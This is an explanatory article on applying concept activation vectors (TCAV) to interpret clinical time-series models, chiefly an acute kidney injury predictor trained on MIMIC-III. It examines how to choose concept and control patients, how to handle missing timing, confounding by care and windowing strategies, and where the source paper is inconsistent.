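# Explaining clinical time-series models with concepts when no one has recorded when each concept was present

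## What a concept-based explanation of a patient-monitoring model is

A clinical time-series model is a computer program that reads a patient's hospital record in chronological order and updates its estimate of how likely some harm is in the next few hours as new entries arrive. Many current models are neural networks, which work internally with long lists of numbers that doctors can't interpret. A concept-based explanation tries to use terms clinicians already know, such as "infection" or "drug toxicity", to describe what the model relies on. A concept is any clinical state or pattern that people can name, and it may involve many measurements.

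Acute kidney injury (AKI), a sudden loss of kidney function, is a common target for these models. Clinicians grade it in three stages, largely from the rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report in *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* that AKI affects 10 to 20% of adults in hospital and more than half of patients in intensive care.

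### A network that reads a stay hour by hour

Tomašev, Glorot and colleagues (2019), in *A clinically applicable approach to continuous prediction of future acute kidney injury*, trained a network on the records of 703,782 adults. It predicted 55.8% of acute kidney injury episodes in hospital up to 48 hours ahead, with two false alerts for every true one. Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020), in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, trained a network of this kind on MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified intensive care records from a Boston hospital, and tried to explain it with concepts. Their model is a useful example because the inputs, the prediction and the explanation are all described.

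The data cover 47,296 adults. Mincu and colleagues divide each record into one-hour time steps and describe each hour with 70,770 features, of which 32,170 are numerical, such as a laboratory value, and 38,600 are yes or no, such as whether staff gave a certain drug. Most features are blank in any given hour. At every time step, the model outputs a probability that AKI of any stage will occur within the next 48 hours.

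The model is a recurrent network, which means that it carries a running summary forward from hour to hour. Its first layer takes the new hour's entries, together with the numbers that the same layer produced an hour earlier, and computes a fresh set of numbers from the two. In the simplest version of such a layer,

a(t) = φ( W·x(t) + U·a(t−1) + b ),

where x(t) holds the entries for hour t, training fixes the values of W, U and b, and φ is a simple curve that keeps the results within bounds. (Mincu and colleagues use a more elaborate unit that also controls how much of the old summary to keep, but the flow is the same.) A second layer does the same with the output of the first, and a third with the output of the second. A last step turns the third layer's numbers into a probability.

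The numbers in a(t) are the network's activations at one layer and one time step. They can be treated as coordinates, so the activations at hour 40 are a point in a space with many dimensions. A patient's trajectory, meaning all the time steps of the stay in order, is then a path through that space. Each point on the path depends on the points before it, so the activations at hour 40 contain information from all of the first 40 hours.

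This model is now dated as a predictor. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.798, where 0.5 is guessing. Lee and colleagues' recurrent model reached 0.926 at the same 48-hour horizon in the hospital that supplied its training data, and 0.851 on MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, where a transformer, a newer type of network, reached 0.900. The patients and selection rules differ, so the exact gaps between these figures aren't meaningful, but it is clear enough that the newer models predict better. The better scores have not made the models easier to understand. When Lee and colleagues imitated continuous monitoring, with a new prediction every 12 hours, the AUROC of the 48-hour recurrent model at a second Korean hospital ranged from 0.498 to 0.851 depending on the time point. A clinician who gets alerts from such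 a model has good reason to ask what caused them.

### Why a ranking of inputs may not answer the question

The usual explanation of a model's prediction is a list of the inputs that mattered most. One way to make the list is occlusion, which means blanking out one input at a time and measuring how much the prediction changes. Another is to compute the gradient, the rate at which the prediction changes with respect to each input.

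Mincu and colleagues applied both occlusion and a gradient method to their AKI model. The top item by occlusion was a "Bair hugger", which is a warming blanket, followed by two entries about nitric oxide, a gas that some ventilated patients inhale. The top item by gradient was Nephrocaps, a vitamin supplement for people with kidney disease. The two lists had little in common apart from creatinine and urea. Creatinine is part of the definition of AKI, and Mincu and colleagues point out that neither one is a cause that a doctor could act on, so finding them on both lists is less reassuring than it looks. They also warn that researchers have not studied closely how the two techniques behave on data this sparse and mixed, so some of the odd rankings may come from the techniques rather than from the model.

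Even a perfect ranking would still need interpretation. A warming blanket does not injure kidneys. Staff use it on patients who are cold, often around surgery, so its place on the list may well reflect a state that the list cannot represent. For one patient at the time of a course of antibiotics, the gradient method put heart rate, breathing rate and the antibiotic vancomycin in the top ten. A doctor might infer infection from that combination, but the list does not show whether the network's activations combine them. The number of scores is also a problem, because a three-day stay in this format has 72 × 70,770 cells, about 5.1 million, and each can get its own score.

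Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, make the same criticism of current methods: they show which individual inputs matter, but not which clinical concepts the model uses. Four clinicians compared explanations in ordinary language, some written from single-input scores and some from named patterns in the activations. By majority vote, they preferred the explanations from named patterns for reasoning about concepts and for suggesting action, while the two kinds were nearly even on faithfulness. When Yeo and colleagues removed the names, the patterns no longer clearly beat the single-input scores. Names therefore help readers a good deal, but they should be checked, because a well-chosen name can also make a wrong explanation easier to believe.

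### TCAV, on stripes and zebras

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) starts with a named concept and looks for it in the network. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, devised it for networks that classify photographs. The networks they explained are long out of date, but Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, still describe TCAV as the foundation of much of the work on concept-based explanation.

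Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter when a trained network labels a photograph "zebra", even though the network's training labels did not include "stripes".

1. Collect examples. The concept group is a set of photographs of striped things, which need not be zebras. The control group is a set of random photographs. For some concepts Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures from a search engine.
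2. Run every photograph through the network, without altering the network, and save the activations at one chosen layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier to the saved activations. It seeks weights w and a constant c such that w·a + c is positive for striped photographs and negative for controls. The points where the sum is exactly zero form a flat boundary between the two groups.
4. Take the normal to that boundary, the direction at right angles to it, pointing to the striped side, and scale it to length one. This is the concept direction, v. The literature calls it a concept activation vector, or CAV.
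5. Take a photograph of a zebra and measure how the network's score for "zebra" responds to a tiny push along v.

The last step is a derivative. If h(a) is the score that the remaining layers compute from activations a, the sensitivity is

S = lim (ε→0) [ h(a + εv) − h(a) ] / ε = ∇h(a) · v.

As a made-up example, a layer has only two activations, the concept direction for stripes is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient ∇h(a) for a particular photograph is (2, −1). Then S = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4, so moving the activations inside the network by 0.01 along the stripe direction, without changing the photograph, raises the zebra score by about 0.004.

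The TCAV score for a class is the share of the class's inputs whose sensitivity is positive. If five zebra photographs have sensitivities of 0.4, 1.1, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.7, four of the five are positive and the score is 0.8. The score would still be 0.8 if the −0.3 were −30, because it depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. A score near 1 means that the concept pushes nearly every input toward the class, a score near 0 means that it pushes nearly every input away, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

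Any two sets of photographs will produce some direction, whether or not it is meaningful. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random controls, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the TCAV score tracks what a network relies on. They wrote captions onto pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, made the captions wrong at different rates, and trained a separate network at each rate. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see whether each had relied on the image or the text. For the two classes they report, cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test. They also showed 50 people saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most, and asked how important the image and the caption were to the network. People answered correctly 52% of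 the time, where chance was 50%. These results are strong evidence for that setting, but the concepts were unusually clean because each caption was either present or absent and the experimenters had added it themselves.

They also tried one medical model, which graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. For the most severe grade, the TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors look for. For mild disease, a type of aneurysm that points to a higher grade also scored high, and the model did often grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

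### Encoded, present, influential

Mincu and colleagues carried TCAV over from photographs to hourly hospital records, and in doing so they separated claims that a phrase like "the model uses infection" runs together. For an AKI model and a patient at hour 30, the claims are these:

| Claim about "infection" | What it means | What the analyst measures |
|---|---|---|
| The model encodes it | Activations differ between examples with infection and examples without | Accuracy of the linear classifier on examples it has not seen |
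| It is present in this patient now | The activations at hour 30, or their recent change, point along the infection direction | Presence score |
| It influences the prediction | The AKI probability would change if the activations moved slightly along that direction | Influence score |

The easiest mistake is to assume that a concept the network encodes also influences its output. An AKI network's activations might separate infected from uninfected patients very well, because infected patients tend to have fevers, while its later layers ignore that information and use creatinine. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that this kind of mismatch occurs. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many areas of the human visual system, but only some of those areas predict how the person will categorise it.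 Language networks encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites a direct test, in which researchers deleted the information a classifier had found and checked whether the network's behaviour changed. They found that a classifier's accuracy need not match the information's importance to the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that work of this kind between 2016 and 2019 produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain, and urges care in drawing conclusions from it.

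A concept's presence in a patient's activations also doesn't determine its influence on the prediction. The activations can line up closely with the infection direction while the AKI probability does not respond to it at all. A patient with no sign of infection may still have a prediction that would climb steeply if the activations moved in that direction. Mincu and colleagues note that an influence score of zero rules out only a local effect, from a small change in the activations at that point, and does not indicate whether the concept is present.

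A failed search for a concept's direction doesn't prove much either. Mincu and colleagues looked for a direction for patients' sex, which was not among the model's inputs, and their classifiers did no better than chance. They did not conclude that the model ignores sex. The patients may have been too varied, or the chosen hours may have missed the relevant changes.

An influence score describes the network's behavior, so even a clear score cannot show that infection caused a patient's kidney injury. The score also applies to a direction in the network, which may not match its label. If the infected patients in the concept group were also sicker in general, the "infection" direction may mostly represent severe illness. Hu and colleagues make the general point that an intervention can establish that part of a network matters without settling what that part does.

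### One label for hundreds of hours

This is fairly straightforward for photographs. A single label records whether a picture is striped, and the network produces one set of activations at the chosen layer to pair with that label.

The model produces a set of activations for every hour of a hospital stay. At the hospital where Lee and colleagues developed their models, the median stay was 4.6 days (about 110 time steps), and a quarter of stays lasted nine days or more (at least 216). An infection might be present for 60 of those hours, or for 20, or come and go, and the record seldom shows which. Mincu and colleagues observe that staff typically enter diagnoses at the end of an admission, so a diagnosis can show that the patient had an infection without giving its onset, the time step at which it began. Drug records include times, but the first dose of an antibiotic marks when someone treated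 a suspected infection, which presumably began earlier.

Because the network has memory, each hour's activations also carry traces of earlier hours. Some sign of an infection may remain in them after the patient has recovered, and it is not obvious whether an analyst should count such an hour as an example of infection or as a control. The linear classifier in TCAV needs a yes-or-no label for every set of activations it learns from, which means 216 hourly labels for a nine-day stay, when the hospital may have recorded only one word.

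## Choosing a concept and finding patients who show it

Hourly labels are scarcer for some concepts than for others. An analyst can check for low blood pressure in almost every hour of an intensive care stay, but sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, may appear only as a billing code for the whole admission. To explain a model with either concept, the analyst needs a rule for sorting patients into a concept group and a control group. The timing information in the record limits which rules are possible.

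### What the record contains about timing

| What the record contains | Example | Hourly labels |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements that settle the question | Mean arterial pressure under 65 mmHg; an organ-failure score | Available by calculation |
| A dated event that stands in for the concept | An antibiotic order, standing in for infection | The event has a time, but the concept's start and end do not |
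| One label for the whole stay or recording | A billing code for sepsis; a report that calls a brain recording abnormal | Missing |
| Nothing reliable | Delirium in a unit that rarely screens for it; whether a drug caused an injury | Missing, and it may be unclear which patients had the concept at all |

Low blood pressure is an easy concept to identify in patient records. Syed (2026), in *Feedback-Robust AI for Patient Knowledge Graphs*, marks a surgical patient as hypotensive whenever the mean arterial pressure, the average pressure over a heartbeat, is below 65 mmHg. Intensive care staff record blood pressure often enough to apply this rule hourly. Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, studied 23,426 patients in MIMIC-III and found that White, Black and Hispanic patients had group averages of 32 to 35 readings in the first 24 hours.

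Organ-failure scores can also be computed every hour, but with more guesswork, because they combine vital signs with laboratory results and staff order laboratory tests only as needed. The patients in Shi and colleagues' study had fewer than three tests of hematocrit, a routine blood measurement, on their first day. An hourly score therefore reuses old results for much of the day, and it may jump when a new result arrives even if the patient's condition changed hours earlier.

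The order table in MIMIC-IV typically gives a date and time for each drug order, according to Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*. To protect privacy, they shifted all of a patient's dates by the same amount, which keeps the intervals between events intact. However, the time of an order doesn't show when the illness behind it was present.

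Diagnosis codes have no times. In MIMIC-III, the hospital generates them for billing at the end of the stay, according to MIMIC's *The diagnoses_icd table*. In MIMIC-IV, trained staff assign them at discharge after reading the signed notes, and MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd* lists five columns for the table, none of them a time. One column ranks the diagnoses, but not in the order they occurred. For example, billing rules require sepsis to be listed second, after the organism that caused it.

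The codes can also be wrong. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (2025) warns that coders may leave out a condition, exaggerate it, or enter one that doctors considered but never confirmed. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (2025) points out that a model given the codes as inputs to predict events in the same admission is using information it would not have at the time of prediction. Choosing example patients by code avoids this second problem because the network never receives the code, but the code doesn't show the hours when the condition was present.

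The same disease can fall in different rows of the table, depending on how it is defined. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* (2026) identifies sepsis in MIMIC-IV by billing codes. The Sepsis-3 clinical definition requires suspected infection together with acute organ dysfunction, and an analyst can estimate when each occurred from orders and measurements. It is worth looking for a definition that allows such estimates before concluding that the timing can't be recovered.

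Some concepts may have no such definition. Delirium, a state of acute confusion, has validated bedside checklists, but *A novel model to label delirium in an intensive care unit* (2021) reports that hospitals use them inconsistently. Researchers then have to ask nurses to review old charts, which takes time and depends on judgment, or infer delirium from what clinicians did. Patients without a delirium entry are poor controls because they may never have been checked.

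### Four concepts in MIMIC-III

Mincu and colleagues turned four concepts into rules for selecting patients, with advice from clinicians. Each rule selects a somewhat different group of patients from the one the concept's name suggests.

The AKI concept is deliberately circular, because the network's task is to predict AKI. A method that could not find AKI in this network's activations would be useless for subtler concepts. The concept group consists of 81 admissions in which the patient's creatinine was normal at first and later rose to the level of stage 2 AKI. The end point is the hour it reached that level. The control group consists of 80 admissions with at least one normal creatinine result and no recorded AKI, and their end point is a random hour.

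Even this definition has weaknesses. It dates the injury to a creatinine test, but the damage presumably began earlier. A patient whom staff seldom tested could have had mild AKI that went unrecorded and been placed among the controls. The end points also differ, since one group is at a crisis and the other is at an ordinary hour. The resulting direction may therefore represent sudden severe illness in general as well as kidney failure.

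Mincu and colleagues used non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), a class of painkillers that can harm the kidneys, to represent nephrotoxicity (kidney damage from a drug or another harmful substance). Patients in the concept group had normal kidney function, received an NSAID, and then developed AKI of any stage. The controls also went from normal kidney function to AKI, but without first receiving an NSAID. Since both groups develop AKI, the classifier cannot tell them apart just by detecting AKI. Kim and colleagues call this a relative concept, because the direction separates the examples from a closely related alternative instead of from random cases.

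Mincu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know whether the drug caused the injury in any of these patients. So a patient who took a painkiller and then lost kidney function because of severe infection counts as an example of nephrotoxicity. The published rule also sets no limit on the time between the drug and the AKI.

The controls may also have kidney damage from drugs, because the rule does not exclude patients who received other drugs that harm the kidneys. It also leaves aspirin off the list of NSAIDs, because including it would have required dose calculations, so some controls may have taken high doses of aspirin. At best, the direction represents the difference between AKI after a listed NSAID and AKI after anything else, which is much narrower than "nephrotoxicity".

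The two groups also differ in the reasons for giving a drug, not only in the drug itself, which is called confounding by treatment. Doctors tend to prescribe NSAIDs for pain, for example after an operation, and to avoid them when a patient's kidneys already look vulnerable. A direction that separates the groups might therefore partly represent recent surgery, or a patient who seemed fairly robust until the AKI.

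The antibiotics concept is a proxy for a proxy. The drugs stand in for bacterial infection, which stands in for sepsis, a known risk factor for AKI. The selection follows the NSAID pattern, so the concept group received an antimicrobial drug before AKI and the controls developed AKI without one. (Mincu and colleagues give the number of drugs as 18, but their appendix lists 36 names.)

An antibiotic prescription usually reflects a clinician's suspicion of infection, which may be wrong. Sometimes antibiotics are prescribed without any such suspicion. Cefazolin, which is on the list, is often given to prevent infection during surgery. The list also includes isoniazid, rifampin, pyrazinamide and ethambutol, which together are the standard treatment for tuberculosis, a disease that usually develops far more slowly than the sepsis the concept is meant to capture. Conversely, a patient with an infection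 that nobody has treated yet can be a control.

A more serious problem is that several of the listed drugs, including vancomycin, gentamicin and colistin, can injure the kidneys. A direction learned from these patients could represent infection, drug toxicity or a mixture of the two. A clinician would want to tell these apart, because infection is a reason to continue the antibiotic and toxicity is a reason to stop it or change the dose.

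The drug entries are also among the network's inputs, so the classifier might succeed by detecting the entry rather than the illness. Mincu and colleagues argue against this, pointing out that in one patient the activations aligned with the direction near the time of the AKI and not when the antibiotic appeared. One patient is weak evidence, and the delay would also be consistent with a drug that damages the kidneys over several days.

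Sex has no timing problem, since the recorded value applies to every hour. Mincu and colleagues included it because Tomašev and colleagues' model had performed worse for women. They compared women's admissions with men's, using only admissions that led to AKI. The network does not receive sex as an input, so a direction could come only from traces of sex in other data. Those traces could be biological, since women tend to have lower creatinine, or they could come from differences in care. Shi and colleagues, for example, found an average of 12.2 temperature readings for men in the first 24 hours and 11.3 for women. The search found no reliable direction, but it did not cover differences between women and men who did not develop AKI.

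### Matching the controls

If the infected patients are 20 years older than the controls, a classifier can separate the groups by age. Mincu and colleagues tried to prevent this by matching the groups on five features: age, sex, length of stay, time from admission to AKI (or to the chosen end point), and death in hospital. They converted each feature to standard units, subtracting the average in the training data and dividing by the standard deviation, so that years of age and days in hospital became comparable. The distance between concept patient i and possible control j is

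d(i, j) = Σₖ | z(i, k) − z(j, k) |,

where z(i, k) is patient i's value for feature k in standard units. An algorithm then chooses a different control for each concept patient so that the sum of all the distances is as small as possible.

Matching each patient in turn to the nearest available control does not guarantee the smallest total distance. In a made-up example, concept patient A is at distance 0.2 from control 1 and 0.3 from control 2, while concept patient B is at distance 0.4 from control 1 and 2.0 from control 2. If A is matched first and takes control 1, B is left with control 2 and the total is 2.2. If A takes control 2 and B takes control 1, the total is only 0.7.

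Pairing patients to get the smallest possible total can still produce some poor pairs, and it does not account for features outside the formula. The five features leave out the reason for admission, recent surgery, chronic illness, other drugs, how sick the patient was on arrival and how closely staff monitored the patient. Mincu and colleagues warn that a missed confounder (some other difference between the groups) can produce a direction that passes the statistical tests. They also warn that an analyst may keep adjusting the procedure until the concept appears. Writing down the groups before looking at any results would help prevent this.

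Matching on death and length of stay also has a drawback, because both are partly consequences of the illness. If infection makes patients more likely to die, matching on death fills the control group with patients who died of something else, and the comparison is then between infection and other fatal conditions. Without that match, the infected group would probably be sicker overall than the controls. Neither choice is clearly right, so it makes sense to try both and see whether the direction changes.

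### How care shapes the record

The matching leaves out how patients were monitored, which is very informative about their outcomes. Shi and colleagues trained models on MIMIC-III to predict death in intensive care within the next 12 hours. A model given patients' characteristics, vital signs and laboratory results had an AUROC of 0.85. A model given only how often staff had measured each variable, and how many hours had no reading, still reached 0.76. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) reports a similar pattern among 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 118 of 174 laboratory tests, the timing of the orders predicted three-year survival better than the results did.

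The AKI network can use this kind of information directly, because Mincu and colleagues gave every numerical input a flag that marks whether it has a value for that hour. In their occlusion ranking, the flag for whether creatinine was measured is among the top 15 items, but the creatinine level is not.

A rule that selects a concept group by drug orders will tend to pick sicker and more closely watched patients, even if the analyst only wanted infected ones. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Patients with life-threatening disease (class four on a standard health scale) had 6.85 times as many days with medication orders as healthy patients (class one), and 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results.

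Monitoring also varies for reasons other than illness. After adjusting for severity and other characteristics, Shi and colleagues found an average of 11.7 temperature readings in the first 24 hours for White patients and 9.7 for Black patients. Race is not one of the matched features, so the concept and control groups may differ in race, and a direction could then reflect some of that difference in care.

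Clinicians' reactions can make an effect appear reversed. Raising a ventilator's breathing rate lowers the carbon dioxide in a patient's exhaled breath, but anesthetists raise the rate when carbon dioxide is climbing, so the two often rise together. In records of 3,442 operations, Syed found that two common statistical methods gave this relationship the wrong sign, even after a correction that used other patients' treatment records as a comparison. Similarly, an antibiotics direction could raise the predicted risk of AKI, even where antibiotics protect patients, because doctors give them to sicker patients.

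### Heart and brain recordings

Labels for a whole recording cause less trouble when the recording is short. AiTiALVSD is a Korean neural network that reads a ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, and estimates whether the heart's main pumping chamber ejects 40% or less of its blood with each beat. *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.971 on 681 patients, then applies TCAV to the network.

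Nine concept sets came from the diagnostic labels in a public ECG collection. They included atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), left and right bundle branch block (faults in the pathways that carry the signal for each beat), and abnormalities in the T wave (the part of the trace where the heart muscle resets). The comparison sets were random ECGs without those features. Bundle branch block usually distorts every beat in a ten-second trace, and the network processes the whole trace at once. Each label therefore corresponds to one set of activations at each layer, as it does for a photograph.

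Many of the scores were very high. In the first of the network's four main blocks, the TCAV score was 0.984 for left bundle branch block, 0.974 for atrial fibrillation and 0.964 for abnormal T waves, so nearly every tested ECG had a positive sensitivity to those concepts. Lee, Jang and colleagues conclude that the network is consistent with medical knowledge.

That conclusion is a little too strong, because they chose all nine concepts for their known links to heart failure. They did not test a recognizable but harmless ECG pattern, which would have shown whether the network responds to these particular faults or to unusual ECGs in general. The concepts also overlap, since they include both conduction disorders and bundle branch block, which is a type of conduction disorder. They acknowledge that the scores describe the model as a whole and do not explain an individual patient's result.

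In *Concept-based AI interpretability in physiological time-series data*, Brenner, Knispel and colleagues (2024) included concepts that should not matter. They worked with electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Their network classified one-minute samples as normal or abnormal with 85.1% accuracy, using labels that specialists had given to whole recordings.

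Six of their concepts came from a separate collection in which annotators had marked when each event started and ended. Three are signs of epilepsy: spikes and sharp waves, and two types of repeating discharge. The other three are eye movements, artifacts (electrical interference, for example) and ordinary background activity. Brenner and colleagues used only the marked stretches, which they could do because their network accepts samples of any length. They compared 75 examples of each concept with random EEGs from people outside the network's training data, and repeated this 100 times with new samples.

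The three epileptic concepts had significant scores in all four layers tested. Eye movements, artifacts and background had no significant effect in the earlier layers, as one would hope, but had a few high scores in the later ones. Brenner and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned a false association, or that the excerpts sometimes contained overlapping events. The classifiers were also least accurate for these concepts, which makes the concept directions noisier. Spikes and sharp waves again scored consistently high when the examples came from a German hospital instead of the American collection.

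They also built concepts from a person's sex and age (at least 60 or at most 30), which apply to a whole recording. Sex showed no consistent influence. Age had significant scores in some layers, possibly because older people were slightly more common in the training data, but the classifiers barely separated the age groups, so these scores are weak evidence. The concepts with marked times gave more convincing results, but marking times takes a lot of expert work. For the German recordings, an experienced epilepsy specialist had to look through video EEGs from 45 patients.

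Cutting out the marked stretch matters because many EEG events are brief. An earlier study by Madsen and colleagues used 60-second windows from the same event collection. Brenner and colleagues object that a window that long may cover several different events, so its label describes only part of the network's input.

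## Deciding which hours count as the concept

After matching the patients, an analyst still has to choose hours. If a patient's creatinine reaches the level of stage 2 AKI at hour 60 of an 80-hour stay, the analyst must decide which of the 80 hours are examples of AKI.

Mincu and colleagues begin with a window in which the concept should appear, such as the 24 hours before the patient reaches stage 2. Control patients get a similar window ending at their own end point. Mincu and colleagues then compare three ways of turning the window into training examples.

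### Three ways to use a window

The end-point strategy takes only the activations from the last hour of the window, so the patient above contributes a single example, a(60). The strategy assumes that these activations can represent the whole window, which is reasonable for a recurrent network because it retains information from earlier hours.

The full-window strategy treats each hour from start to end as a separate example. One patient contributes a(36), a(37) and so on up to a(60), all labelled "AKI". This assumes that each of those hours shows an important part of the pattern. In practice, Mincu and colleagues aimed for about ten evenly spaced hours per patient. They also tried choosing hours at random, and choosing hours when the network had correctly predicted AKI, and found no significant effect on the results.

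The difference strategy subtracts the activations at the start from those at the end and uses the result, a(60) − a(36), as one example. It assumes the concept is a change, so anything constant should cancel out. In a made-up case, one activation reflects age and another reflects illness. An older patient with the concept goes from (5, 1) to (5, 4), while a younger control stays at (2, 1). A classifier using the end activations could separate these two patients by age or by illness, but their differences, (0, 3) and (0, 0), differ only in illness.

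Real activations are messier than this, and subtraction can only remove a trait that the network already represents at the start of the window. In the paper's main text, the window for the AKI concept starts at admission, when the network has received almost no data about the stay. In the appendix, it starts 12 hours before AKI, so subtraction should remove much more.

The position of the window matters as much as the strategy. The AKI window ends when the patient reaches stage 2, so nearly all hours labeled "AKI" come before that point. Since the network predicts AKI up to 48 hours ahead, its activations in this window should already reflect rising risk. The direction may therefore be close to "high predicted risk", which is acceptable for a sanity check but would be a poor explanation.

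For the painkiller (NSAID) concept, one of the windows covers the 24 hours before AKI, regardless of when the patient received the drug. If a patient gets ketorolac six hours before AKI, hours from before the dose can be used as examples of drug toxicity. Another window runs from the drug to the AKI, which solves this problem for the concept group. But the controls never received an NSAID before their AKI, so they have no dose to mark the start of the window, and the published description gives no rule for choosing a starting hour.

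Mincu and colleagues did not build an end-point direction for NSAIDs, because both groups end in AKI. That reason isn't decisive, since activations at the hour of AKI could still differ according to what led to it, and the concept is supposed to capture that difference.

### Window labels for training, whole-stay labels for testing

All of the directions come from windows. Mincu and colleagues use whole-trajectory labels only afterwards, to test whether a direction also works at other hours. They apply the classifier to every time step of series that were not used to train it, and they need a label for each step to score the results.

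They know when each concept starts in their synthetic data, so they use the true hourly labels there. For hospital patients, they treat the true hourly labels as unknown and mark every hour of a concept patient's stay as positive and every hour of a control patient's stay as negative. These labels affect the score but not the direction. Training on them would change the direction too, which is a separate problem.

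For AKI, some of these labels are certainly wrong. The selection rule requires concept patients to have had normal creatinine before their kidneys failed, so each has hours without AKI that the test counts as positive, and even a perfect detector of AKI could not score 100%.

Mincu and colleagues also knew more about when AKI was present than their procedure implies. To train the network, they needed an AKI label at every time step, which they calculated from creatinine. They could have scored the AKI direction against hourly labels from the same source. Creatinine tests are too infrequent to date the injury exactly, but these labels would have been much better than calling the whole stay positive. They could not have done this for drug toxicity or infection.

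### Synthetic series with known onsets

The synthetic dataset has 10,000 series of 100 time steps, each with ten numerical features. Mincu and colleagues built in two concepts, each tied to its own five features and its own outcome. Before a concept's onset, its features are random noise. From the onset onward, they are noise plus a wave of fixed size and frequency, and the concept's outcome switches on at the same time. In series without the concept, its features remain noise throughout.

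They trained a three-layer recurrent network to predict the outcomes, and it reached an AUROC of 0.927 on 1,000 new series. They learned each concept direction from 100 validation series on which the network was at least 80% accurate, using a window from the onset to 25 steps later. They tested the directions at every time step of 500 other series. The table gives the range over both concepts and all three layers. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive and on negative examples, so guessing gives 50%.

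| Strategy | Held-out samples from the window | All time steps of other series |
|---|---|---|
| End point | 85–95% | 83–93% |
| Full window | 89–93% | 87–91% |
| Difference | 70–76% | 76–84% |

The end-point and full-window strategies are practically tied on the other series, averaging 88.9% and 89.0% over the six cases. The difference strategy is clearly worse. Three of its six classifiers were not significantly better than chance after correction for multiple comparisons, although the main text describes all the strategies' directions as significant.

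Because the hourly labels are correct, these results do show that the method can find a concept with a sudden onset. A series with the concept also looks just like a control until the onset, so a classifier can't do well by recognizing the series itself.

Hospital data are harder than the synthetic data in two ways. The planted wave in the synthetic data never grows, fades or responds to treatment, so the activations 25 steps after onset probably look much like those 50 steps after it, which favors the end-point strategy. Hospital patients with the concept may also differ from controls from the first hour, a difference the synthetic data don't include. Mincu and colleagues caution that the simplicity of the data may partly explain the good results.

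### Accuracy on hospital records

For the hospital concepts, the next table gives accuracy on held-out samples from the same windows or time points as the training samples.

| Concept and strategy | Samples (concept / control) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKI, end point | 81 / 80 | 91.2% | 87.0% | 80.8% |
| AKI, last 12 hours | 317 / 306 | 87.0% | 80.2% | 75.6% |
| AKI, last 24 hours | 599 / 572 | 88.5% | 82.0% | 76.2% |
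| AKI, difference | 81 / 80 | 90.0% | 85.2% | 75.0% |
| NSAIDs, last 24 hours | 480 / 472 | 79.6% | 66.5% | 60.3% |
| NSAIDs, drug to AKI | 503 / 470 | 82.9% | 70.7% | 65.7% |
| NSAIDs, difference | 65 / 65 | 75.2% | 72.2% | 67.9% |
| Antibiotics, last 24 hours | not given | 61.0% | 64.8% | 63.4% |

All of these are significantly better than chance. The search for a sex direction failed, with accuracies between 48.9% and 52.0% (reported in the appendix). A single label for the whole trajectory is correct for sex, so a sex direction, if found, would have allowed a fair test of whether a direction holds across a stay.

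The end-point strategy has the highest accuracy for AKI in every layer. It also has the easiest task, since it compares patients at the moment of stage 2 AKI with patients at an ordinary hour.

The full-window accuracies may be slightly too high. The 599 concept samples for the last 24 hours come from 81 admissions, about seven hours each, and neighboring hours of one stay have similar activations. If the resampling put some of a patient's hours into training and others into the held-out set, the classifier could score well partly by learning patterns specific to that patient. Mincu and colleagues say that they stratified the resampling "where relevant", but they don't say whether they kept each patient's hours together.

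For NSAIDs, accuracy drops sharply from the first recurrent layer to the third. The first layer is closest to the inputs, so some of its 80% accuracy may come from the drug entry itself. By the third layer, which feeds the prediction, much of the difference between the groups is gone.

The results on other patients, scored at all hours, look much worse. For AKI, accuracy on the concept patients fell to about 30% with the end-point strategy and about 40% with the difference strategy. Mincu and colleagues report that the full-window direction performed better, and they chose the 24-hour version for the rest of their analysis. For NSAIDs, the full-window directions scored about 55 to 65% on both concept and control patients, while the difference direction gave unstable results.

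The paper is inconsistent about several details that affect how much weight these figures can bear:

- The main text refers to LSTM units in the network and the appendix to GRU units, which are two different designs for a recurrent layer.
- The area under the precision-recall curve, a measure suited to rare events, is 0.491 for the 48-hour prediction in the main text and 0.446 in the appendix.
- The main text gives an AUROC of 0.862 for women and 0.845 for men, but only 0.798 for everyone, which is hard to reconcile if all three describe the same model and test set.
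- Accuracy for the sex concept reaches 59.1% in the main text and only 52.0% in the appendix.
- The methods section takes the patients for the concept directions from the validation set in one place and from the training set in another.

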